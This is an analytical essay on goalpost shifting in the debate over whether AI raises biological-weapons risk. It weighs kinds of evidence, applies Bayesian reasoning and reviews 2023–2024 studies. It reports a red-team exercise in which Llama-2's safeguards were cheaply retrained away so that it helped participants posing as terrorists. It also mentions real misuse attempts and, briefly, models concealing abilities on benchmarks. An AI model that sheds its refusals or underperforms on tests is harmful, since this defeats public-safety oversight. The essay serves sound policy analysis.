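# Goalpost shifting in the dispute over AI and biological weapons risk

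## The dispute and the kinds of evidence in it

A biological weapon is a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin from a living organism, that someone prepares for release against people. Attacks are rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest case in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Since 2023 researchers have tried to find out whether access to AI systems, above all large language models, raises the chance that someone builds and uses a biological weapon, and by how much. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can explain a laboratory procedure, or suggest why an experiment failed, to anyone who asks.

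Governments and companies are already acting on provisional answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Britain has put £100 million of public money into an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose job includes stopping AI from helping anyone build a weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

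Researchers have produced many results, but people still hold both main views. Each side now suspects the other of goalpost shifting, which means changing one's stated standard of evidence after learning a result, in a way that protects one's conclusion. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what people on each side claimed and what each kind of study can show.

### What the two sides hold

Proponents hold that AI already adds materially to the risk of biological attack, or soon will. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the stronger view that existing models already raise the risk. They also argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice or from a teacher, and that written instructions do not fully convey.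 In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, listed a large bioweapon incident within a year among the things that might come next, but qualified this with "potentially".

Other proponents claim less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a capable chatbot could give people who want to kill on a large scale the skill to do it, which such people have rarely had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says only that the company could once give an assurance that its models were well below the danger line and now cannot. That is a weaker claim than it sounds. Someone can think a catastrophe quite improbable, decline to rule it out, and still want safeguards because being wrong would do so much harm.

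Skeptics hold that the added risk is small or unproven, and their reasons also differ. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but left open what later models might do. In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considered the net effect of chatbots relatively limited, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr, but he expects that models built specifically for biological research could change this. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills to use a bioweapon does not necessarily make a person want to use one. American universities, she said, award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet hardly any attacks have followed. Her argument, unlike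 Endy's, might hold even if chatbots became much more capable.

Many people hold intermediate positions. Epoch AI, a research institute, judged that existing tests give no strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons with AI, but it found the risk plausible and thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a June 2025 roundtable of over 50 experts, warns against overconfidence in either direction.

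If proponents are right, gains on tests should carry over into practice: trials with better models and more capable users should find larger effects, companies should catch more people trying to use AI to make biological weapons, and eventually there should be an attack or a near miss in which AI made the difference. If skeptics are right, the gains should shrink in laboratory work, and attacks should stay about as rare as they were. The absence of an AI-enabled attack so far does very little to show which view is right. If AI had tripled the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, the chance of a year without one would have fallen only from 99% to 97%.

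### Uplift, and two ways of stating it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. The comparison has to be with the internet, because a would-be attacker already has a search engine.

Suppose that 100 people try a task with the internet and 10 succeed, while another 100 try it with both the internet and AI and 20 succeed. AI doubled the success rate, a risk ratio of 2, and raised it by 10 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but they can give different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling but adds only one point, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 10 points but has a ratio of only 1.2. When success is rare, an author can therefore make the effect of AI look alarming by quoting the ratio or trivial by quoting the points.

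The choice matters when an analyst uses a study to estimate how much AI helps someone build a real weapon. Nobody knows the success rate for a real weapon without AI, though it is surely lower than for a study task. If it is 1 in 1,000 and the doubling carries over, AI raises the chance to 2 in 1,000. If the 10 added points carry over instead, AI raises it to about 1 in 10, which is absurd. The ratio seems safer to carry over, but it may not stay constant either, since AI may help more with an easy task than with a hard one, or the reverse.

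This is even more complicated for a whole project, because every step has to succeed and the chances multiply. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this point about the tasks in its own laboratory trial. If AI raises the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to about 8%, or roughly two and a half times. If the project also has a sixth step at which almost everyone fails and AI is no help, the ratio stays the same but the difference in percentage points shrinks to almost nothing. Proponents tend to think about steps where AI helps, while skeptics tend to think about the step where it doesn't.

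Some authors use "uplift" more loosely. Anthropic's report on misuse defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. Investigators have to estimate this by judgement.

### From test scores to real attempts

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, a non-profit that builds tests of AI systems, ranks the kinds of evidence. Arguments from first principles rank lowest, followed by tests of models, laboratory studies with human participants, and real incidents. Written planning exercises fit between the tests and the laboratory studies.

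A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A company can rerun it on every new model, but it measures only what the model can answer, not how well people can use those answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions written by virologists, the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, while novices working with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. Newer models may account for part of that gap, but people may also get much less from a model if they cannot tell good answers from bad ones. A score can also overstate a model's own ability if the answers leaked into its training data, or understate it if the testers prompt the model badly or the model conceals what it can do.

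SecureBio values benchmarks mainly because they are inexpensive, repeatable and easy to compare across models. It adds that they can show that a system is not dangerous, but not that it is. If a model lacks some piece of knowledge even after testers have tried hard to draw it out, it probably cannot supply that knowledge to an attacker. A high score does not show that a model could help an attacker succeed, because the questions may have missed whatever actually stops attackers. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, points out that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a company can seldom use one to rule out danger.

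In a controlled planning exercise, the organisers give some participants internet access and others internet access plus a model, ask everyone for a written plan of an attack, and have experts score the plans. This tests people using a model rather than the model alone. Peppin and colleagues fault an early exercise with students for having no control group, since without one nobody can tell what the model added to an ordinary search. Even with a control group, participants don't have to obtain materials, get an experiment to work or release anything, so the experts can only judge whether the plan would have succeeded. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better access to information with those later stages.

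Wet-lab trials partly fill the gap. Researchers randomly assign participants to do physical laboratory work with or without AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot of this kind, calls what such trials measure "real uplift", to distinguish it from uplift in knowledge. Tacit knowledge matters in these trials because a participant who understands the instructions may still spoil the experiment. The largest trial, with 153 novices in 2025, found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many participants completed all the core tasks.

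Trials also have limits. If few people succeed in either group, one or two lucky participants can change the result. SecureBio warns that a poor choice of participants, task or duration can leave a trial unable to detect the danger, yet readers may take its result as proof of safety. A trial that covers only laboratory work also doesn't test whether participants could deliver a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, succeeded in making the chemical weapon but bungled its release.

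Trials are also slow. METR says the 2025 trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The two organisations disagree somewhat about costs. SecureBio says benchmarks cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and trials cost millions, while METR puts the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, the virology test at an estimated $0.4 million and another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million.

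Reports of attempted misuse are the closest evidence to a real attack. Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which researchers used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Google reported in the same week that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. Such reports show that people seek this help, and something about who they are. But they have no control group, so they are weak evidence of how much AI added. In one case Anthropic judged that its model had given mainly clerical help. That may well be right, but the company was assessing its own product.

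Intent is also hard to establish. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them meant harm. Nobody can infer from these reports how common such cases are, because a company sees only its own service and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Clearer evidence of bad intent comes from outside biology. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for purposes including designing explosive devices.

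Even a biological attack might not settle the dispute. SecureBio guesses that the first attackers to use AI will be people who could almost have managed without it, and investigators would then have to prove that the small amount of help AI gave was decisive.

### Who the attacker is

Much of the dispute depends on which kind of attacker a speaker has in mind. Novices, who have little or no laboratory training, are by far the largest group and the one Amodei worries about. Their chance of success without help is tiny. Trained scientists already have the bench skills and might use AI to save time or to cover a missing speciality. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. State programmes have laboratories, money and staff; the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers. A state hardly needs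 a chatbot to teach it technique, and the fear is that AI could help it design a more dangerous weapon than it could otherwise make. Participants in the American roundtable distinguished between lowering the barriers for many people and raising the ceiling for experts.

People can easily reach the wrong conclusion when they mix these actors up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and a trained scientist's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance triples while the scientist's grows by only a quarter, but AI adds 25 times as many expected successes per scientist who tries as per novice. Novices are the greater worry only if more than 25 times as many of them make the attempt, and nobody has a good estimate of that. A state's gain might not appear in its success rate, because its programme could succeed with or without AI and AI could make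 the resulting weapon deadlier.

The best laboratory evidence is about novices, partly because, as METR notes, experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Anthropic's five cases, by contrast, all involve trained scientists, several of them in state-supported work. Whether we can learn anything about such scientists from results about novices is a matter of judgement. METR thinks we can, because models' scores in different fields seem to rise together.

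### The two complaints

Proponents complain that skeptics dismiss every benchmark gain as unrealistic, objecting first that multiple-choice exams are not laboratory work and then, when models do well on practical troubleshooting, that troubleshooting on a screen is not laboratory work either. SecureBio argues that people who reject all such tests are asking for better evidence than the field can supply, given what trials cost and how often new models come out. Skeptics can answer that the demand is not new, since Peppin and colleagues asked for studies of the whole chain from intention to release in 2024, before models had overtaken the virologists.

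Skeptics complain in turn that proponents dismiss every null result as out of date. The proponents have a point about dates. One participant in the American roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had used models created in 2022, and METR counted four new frontier models that appeared while the 2025 trial was running. But at that pace every trial is out of date by the time anyone can read it, so proponents can make the same objection to any null result.

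Proponents can argue that a trial's age weakens only a null result. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article reasoned that if one model gives uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too, so a positive result still holds as models improve. By the same reasoning, a null result stops applying when the next model is released. A skeptic will point out that no trial could then count against the proponents for more than a few months.

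## How to tell a fair reinterpretation from a moved goalpost

Both complaints are about people who dispute the test and keep their view when a result looks bad for it. Sometimes they are right to do so.

Astronomers have reinterpreted contrary evidence both well and badly. For decades after the discovery of Uranus in 1781, they could not reconcile its orbit with Newton's theory of gravitation. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that the pull of an unseen planet would explain the discrepancy, and a year later observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explains Mercury's orbit without it. *How to never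 be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a review of how beliefs survive contrary evidence, uses both stories. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way each time, so no one could have told from his reasoning alone which planet was real.

### Why no result tests a claim alone

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a scientist never tests a single hypothesis, only a group of them. When a prediction fails, the scientist learns that something in the group is wrong, but not which part. The group includes auxiliary assumptions, which are beliefs about the test itself, such as that it can detect the effect. Without them, the result has no bearing on the main claim. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended Duhem's argument to all beliefs, including those of logic and mathematics.

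A failed prediction shows that either the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, according to *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*. A theory rarely implies an observation without such assumptions. *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* sets out the simplest account of refutation, which omits them and treats a theory as false if it implies an observation that doesn't occur.

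If AI materially helps novices with laboratory work, the AI group in a trial should do better, assuming that the participants can use the model properly, the tasks are neither trivial nor hopeless, the trial has enough people, and the model is about as good as the one an attacker would have. After a null result (no statistically significant difference between the groups), a proponent could give up the claim of material help or any of these assumptions.

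Results that support a claim also depend on auxiliary assumptions, and a prediction can come true because one of those assumptions is false. For example, a model can score well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data. So questioning a result isn't in itself cheating, whether a skeptic questions a high score or a proponent questions a null result. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics questioned the telescope. They turned out to be wrong, but the instrument was unfamiliar and many other telescopes of 1610 were too poor to show what he had seen.

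### How much blame the test should take

Gershman describes a Bayesian way to divide the blame. A Bayesian treats a belief as a probability and revises it according to how likely the result was under each hypothesis.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI materially helps novices, and a trial's results are about to be published. If AI helps and the trial can detect the help, the chance of a null result is 10%. If AI helps but the trial can't detect it, the chance is 90%. If AI doesn't help, the chance is 95%.

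What she should believe after a null result depends on how much she trusted the trial. Say she thought it 40% likely that the trial could detect the help. Then the chance of a null result if AI helps is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, and her belief that AI helps becomes

0.5 × 0.58 / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.38.

If she had thought it 90% likely, the same steps give about 0.16.

| Chance that the trial could detect the help | Overall chance of a null result | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
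|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

Now suppose she trusted the trial at 90%, saw the null result, and then claimed she had never given it more than a 40% chance of detecting anything. She would report a belief of 0.38 when she was entitled to only 0.16. Someone who had doubted the trial from the start would report the same 0.38 and give the same reasons. Nobody could tell the two apart from what they said afterwards, so she has to state any doubt before the result is known.

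A null result gives her a weak reason to trust the trial less, and the calculation already includes it. If she was 90% confident in the trial before the result, she should still be about 84% confident afterward. To get down to 40%, she would need other information, such as a discovery that half the participants never opened the chatbot.

Her starting belief matters as well. Gershman gives a simplified formula for a result that would be impossible if the claim h and the auxiliary assumption a were both true, and certain otherwise:

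P(h | result) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

A null result should weaken someone's belief in a claim less if they were more confident in the claim and less confident in the assumption behind the test. For example, a person who starts out 90% sure that AI helps, and 40% sure that the trial is a reliable test, should still be about 85% sure that AI helps after a null result. Gershman stresses that such a person need not be biased. People who change their minds very little may be reasoning correctly from a strong prior belief.

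This also makes the account easy to abuse. *When Rituals Fail*, a discussion of Gershman's proposal, gives the example of a rainmaking ceremony that brings no rain. The believers blame someone in the community who broke a taboo, and if their faith in the ceremony is strong enough, that explanation is reasonable according to the formula. Gershman calls it an unresolved question whether people actually reason this way. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* criticizes a theory in neuroscience more harshly, arguing that if its defenders can adjust the prior beliefs after each failure, they can explain any result. It proposes fixing the priors and the predictions in advance.

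Weak evidence also adds up. At 40% trust, one null result lowers belief from 0.5 to 0.38, and three from separately designed trials would lower it to about 0.19. If all three trials shared a flaw, so that either all of them could detect the help or none could, belief would fall only to about 0.34. Proponents who dismiss several null results in a row therefore need to explain whether the same objection applies to all of them. If they raise a new objection each time, they have much less excuse for leaving their belief unchanged.

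### The expected-belief rule

Before a test, a person's belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after it, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

Here H is the claim and E is one of the two possible results. In the 40% row of the table, a null result has a probability of 0.765 and lowers her belief to 0.379, while a positive result has a probability of 0.235 and raises it to 0.894. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, which is her starting belief.

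Suppose instead that she would count a positive result as support but a null result as neutral, because "the trial was too weak to show anything". Her expected belief after the trial is then 0.894 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.765, or about 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 she started with. If she has grounds for 0.59, she should already believe it before the trial. Somebody who counted a null result as support for the skeptics and a positive one as neutral would make the same mistake in the other direction, with an expected belief of about 0.41.

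The rule allows the two results to move her estimate by different amounts. In the 40% row, a null result lowers it by only 12 points, while a positive result would raise it by 39. The small drop is fair because she thought a null result about three times as likely as a positive one. So someone can fairly say that a null result hardly matters only if they expected it. If she told a newspaper the month before that the trial would surely find a large effect, she can't then say that a null result was to be expected from such a weak trial.

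Not every philosopher fully accepts the rule, which is technically called the martingale property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real opinions often break it because people's beliefs drift in directions they could have foreseen. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst rejects the standard assumptions behind the rule and holds that such drift can be rational. Dorst may be right, but this would be an awkward defence for either side in the AI dispute, because anyone who used it would have to admit they knew before the trial began which way it would move them.

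### What people do with unwelcome results

The best-known experiment on this is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which study used which method, so the method alone could not explain the students' responses.

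Supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated how well two studies were conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. One study found deterrence and the other found none. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points higher. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

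When students who supported capital punishment had read only the conclusion of the study against deterrence, they reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment, as one would hope. After they read how the study worked, along with criticisms of it and replies to them, they reported having moved 0.7 points in favour. These differences are small, and Lord, Ross and Lepper did not report how much individual students varied. But the students seem to have needed some methodological objections before they could treat an unwelcome result as support for their own view, and every study of AI and biology comes with plenty of such objections.

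Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the design online with 118 people and got nearly the same result. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points better conducted, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points better. But Guess and Coppock don't accept that the evidence drove the two groups apart. The original students had only reported how far they thought they had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no later study that compared opinions measured before and after has found polarisation. The original also lacked a control condition. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

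The finding that people judge a study by its conclusions has held up, but the evidence that reading studies makes their views more extreme is poor. Someone can judge a study quite unfairly and still learn from it.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists too judged research reports to be better when the reports agreed with what they already believed. The effect appeared both in an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists. Among the students, it was larger for those with stronger beliefs, and larger for general verdicts on a study than for specific judgements about its methods.

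*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes a survey on extrasensory perception. Koehler sent descriptions of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and to 131 people on the lists of organisations that doubt such claims. The versions varied in whether the experiment was careful or sloppy and whether its result was positive or negative. Recipients rated the work on seven-point scales. Both groups preferred experiments whose results agreed with their views. The doubters did so somewhat more, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the doubters replied, about 113 people in total, so the comparison between the groups is shaky. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the side backed by orthodox science must be the more even-handed one.

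Marking a study down for its conclusion can be reasonable, because a study that conflicts with a great deal of other evidence is more likely to contain a mistake. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, and gave the example of reported herbal cures for cancer. But people may also mark a study down because they dislike its conclusion, which isn't a good reason for suspicion. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies, with 4,010 participants in all, that tried to separate the two reasons. Some participants judged the quality of a piece of politically relevant research before they knew its result, and others judged it afterwards. Measured against the earlier judgements, which served as the impartial standard, the later ones were biased independently by what participants believed and by what they wanted to be true.

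Stating a belief in advance doesn't remove the bias toward evidence that confirms it. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people say what they expected a study to find before they read it, and those whose expectations matched the findings still rated the study's methods more highly. An advance statement is useful because other people can compare it with what its author says later.

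### When the same result can fairly drive people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that both sides can become more confident after the same trial without either being irrational. For example, Alice and Bob might see an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, Alice will conclude that Smith is the better player and Bob will conclude that Jones is, without either making an error of reasoning.

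Jern and colleagues apply the idea to capital punishment. In their model, Alice is 80% sure that it deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the experts agree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't deter murder, and he also expects the experts to disagree with him. Both assume that a study is usually right if the expert consensus is right, but no better than a coin toss if the consensus is wrong, because researchers then bias their work. After reading two studies with opposite results, Alice should be about 88% sure that capital punishment deters murder and Bob about 88% sure that it doesn't, because each has a reason to regard the unwelcome study as the biased one.

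Two people can't diverge like this if they agree on how probable the result is under each hypothesis. They must already disagree about some further factor, such as who has the white pieces or whether researchers are biased. Jern and colleagues claim only that the original data can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned this way.

Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results. Some participants had background information that made one test far more believable than the other, which should have made them more certain of their first diagnosis. Of those who were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call their support "qualified", which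 seems right, because people moved somewhat in the direction the theory recommends but many didn't follow it.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly made a related argument in 2008. Someone who examines an unwelcome study more closely may find real flaws in it, and is entitled to take them into account. I think most people would agree with this. But if every study has flaws, someone who looks for them only in unwelcome studies will end up with a long list of true objections to one side's work and a distorted view of the evidence as a whole.

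Jern and colleagues discuss another case, closer to the dispute over biological weapons. In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. Perhaps supporters expected breakdowns and cared whether the containment worked, while opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. When an AI company reports that it has blocked someone seeking help with a pathogen, a skeptic can likewise conclude that the safeguards work, while a proponent can conclude that people are trying to get such help. Both readings could be fair, provided each person already viewed blocked attempts that way before the report came out.

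A null result in a trial leaves less room for this. In the worked example, a null result is more probable if AI doesn't help than if it does, however little one trusts the trial. Even someone who is certain that the trial could detect nothing should lower their probability that AI helps from 0.5 to 0.49. A proponent who is more worried after a null result must be relying on something else, perhaps another measurement from the same trial, and should identify it. Dorst adds that explanations like Jern and colleagues' still satisfy the expected-belief rule, so they don't excuse a person who could have predicted that the trial would leave her more confident.

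### Four questions for each rereading

No formula can decide from the outside whether someone has moved a goalpost, because nobody else knows what probabilities that person had in mind. But four questions make it harder to hide:

1. Was the objection on record before the result?
2. Would its author have raised it against the opposite result?
3. Does it predict something new that can be checked?
4. Did belief move at all?

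An objection should be dated and reasonably specific to count as on record. "Trials are difficult" would excuse any outcome, whereas "a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate" is a claim that can be checked. The objection should also come from the same person who is accused of moving the goalpost. Suppose one skeptic has always demanded laboratory evidence and another has always accepted benchmarks. If a newspaper quotes the second skeptic one year and the first the next, skeptics as a group will seem to have changed their standard when neither person did. A late objection can still be a good one, particularly if it depends on something that only came out with the result, such as how rarely participants used the model. But its author then has to show that this new information prompted the objection.

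The best way to find out whether someone would have raised an objection against the opposite result is to show them the methods with the result removed, as *Of preferences and priors* did. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, offers a similar test because neither side yet knows whom the result will favour. Usually the only evidence is the person's record. A proponent who calls a trial of 150 people too small, but who has praised a positive trial of 30, appears inconsistent. Some objections properly apply to only one outcome, such as the objection that the tested model is outdated. A proponent can consistently raise it against null results alone, but must then accept that a null result with a current model would count against their view.

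The demand for new predictions comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thought that scientists always protect their central theories by adjusting the assumptions around them, and that they make progress when the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. When Le Verrier proposed the planets Neptune and Vulcan, he predicted where each would be, so astronomers could check. They found Neptune but never found Vulcan. Physicists who wanted to save the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, proposed an effect of exactly the size needed to cancel a measurement that conflicted with their theory. Karl Popper complained that this only restored agreement between theory and experiment.

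An objection to a test can itself be tested. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes of light from a radioactivity experiment that Ernest Rutherford's assistants could not see. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by testing Pettersson's assistants under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted, and they reported just as many flashes. Similarly, a proponent who blames a null result on participants' inexperience with chatbots should expect practised users to do better in the next trial. A skeptic who says that benchmark scores don't carry over to laboratory work should expect people whose answers improve with AI to keep failing at the physical tasks. If the expected result doesn't appear and the person who predicted it merely finds another explanation, that damages their case much more than the original objection did.

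Whether someone's belief moved is often the hardest thing to establish. A small movement may be fair. Someone who was 95% sure that AI helps, and who trusted the trial at 40%, need only fall to about 92%, which nobody would notice in an interview. A token concession proves little if the person had trusted the trial highly, because they should have moved a long way. If someone hasn't published probabilities, the best check is to compare what they predicted, recommended and treated as decisive before the result with what they said after it.

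## 2023 and 2024, from demonstrations without controls to two null results

The first studies of whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon used 2023 models. Those models were far less capable than today's, so the studies are not a sound basis for judging the current risk. But people on both sides wrote down their expectations before the first controlled results came out in January 2024, which lets us compare what they said before and after.

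### Two exercises without an internet-only group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an hour-long class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate training in science split into three groups of three or four and used chatbots, including GPT-4, to try to learn how someone might cause a pandemic. By the end, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make viruses capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

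Peppin and colleagues faulted this exercise for having no control group. Every group had chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. Soice and colleagues called the work a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and conceded that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through causing a pandemic. The exercise still became influential. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) recalled in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a news story about it in *Science* set off many reports, which helped bring the subject to senior policymakers.

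In October 2023 an overlapping team, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, published a second exercise, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They studied Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had made public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Retraining Llama-2 this way had cost about $200.

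Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours asking both the original model and an altered one how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They were supposed to pose openly as terrorists, and 11 of them consistently did. The original model almost always refused such requests, while the altered one almost always tried to help. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close.

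This is decent evidence that removing safeguards changes what a model will tell people, but it isn't evidence of uplift, because nobody attempted the task without a model. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that language models make it quicker to find and easier to understand. An internet-only group would have been the obvious way to test that claim.

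### A forecast that has now fallen due

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee for a hearing on 25 July, Amodei (2023) reported that Anthropic had spent six months studying the biological weapons risk from AI with biosecurity experts. They found that AI systems at the time could fill in some of the harder steps in producing a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in "2-3 years", Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless there were suitable guardrails.

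In the remarks Fox News quoted from the hearing, Amodei left out the condition about guardrails. Reuters reported that he thought AI could not yet help build a biological weapon and that the risk was "medium-term".

Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026, but it is hard to say whether he was right. He forecast a capability, so the lack of an attack doesn't refute him. He gave no probability for the "substantial risk", and didn't say how anyone would recognise that a system had filled in "all the missing pieces". The forecast's condition makes it even harder to test, because Anthropic and its main competitors tightened their safeguards in 2025. If a skeptic points out that their chatbots have not enabled an attack, Amodei can answer that the safeguards worked. The fairest check would be to see what people can do with a model that has no safeguards.

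The extrapolation was also looser than Amodei's word for it, "straightforward", suggests. He said that the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth by a factor of about 30 to 8,000 over two to three years. Amodei did not explain in his testimony how this growth would translate into skill at biology. Anthropic's unpublished results may have shown this, but he offered details only in private briefings.

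### What the critics asked for

Late in 2023 the blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the evidence behind proposals to restrict open-weight models. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in a prominent policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many of them led back to the MIT classroom exercise.

1a3orn wanted evidence that language models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, which requires a comparison with the internet. 1a3orn also wanted evidence that lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If missing information accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, and obtaining materials or getting the work to succeed accounts for the rest, a perfect tutor would remove only 0.1% of the difficulty.

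Some of the cited works had been more careful than the people who cited them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that language models could make existing knowledge more accessible and so might lower the barriers to misuse. But 1a3orn pointed out that the paper left open how much better the models were than search engines at teaching this knowledge. 1a3orn conceded that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" but complained that outsiders could see only the conclusions, not the data.

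1a3orn's harshest charge was that the research was "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world". This objection is serious under the expected-belief rule, because if a study without a control group will look alarming whether or not AI helps, its result should not change beliefs about uplift. 1a3orn also suggested a motive, noting that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations involved.

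One of the researchers behind the Llama-2 exercise replied in the comments below the essay. The team had considered an internet-only group but decided against it, and the researcher accepted that their paper did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk for non-experts. But the researcher maintained that future models would, and hoped that more rigorous studies from RAND and others would make the risks "(or lack thereof)" clearer within months. The comment is unusually useful because it was written before RAND had any results.

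In the essay, 1a3orn asked for a comparison with the internet and an account of the real obstacles, but never said how large an advantage over the internet would be persuasive. In the comments, 1a3orn urged biosecurity researchers to say what would count as evidence that language models don't add to the risk. This was good advice, but 1a3orn had not fully specified what would count as evidence that they do.

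### Fifteen teams at RAND

In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a study with the control group that earlier demonstrations had lacked. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams of three play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

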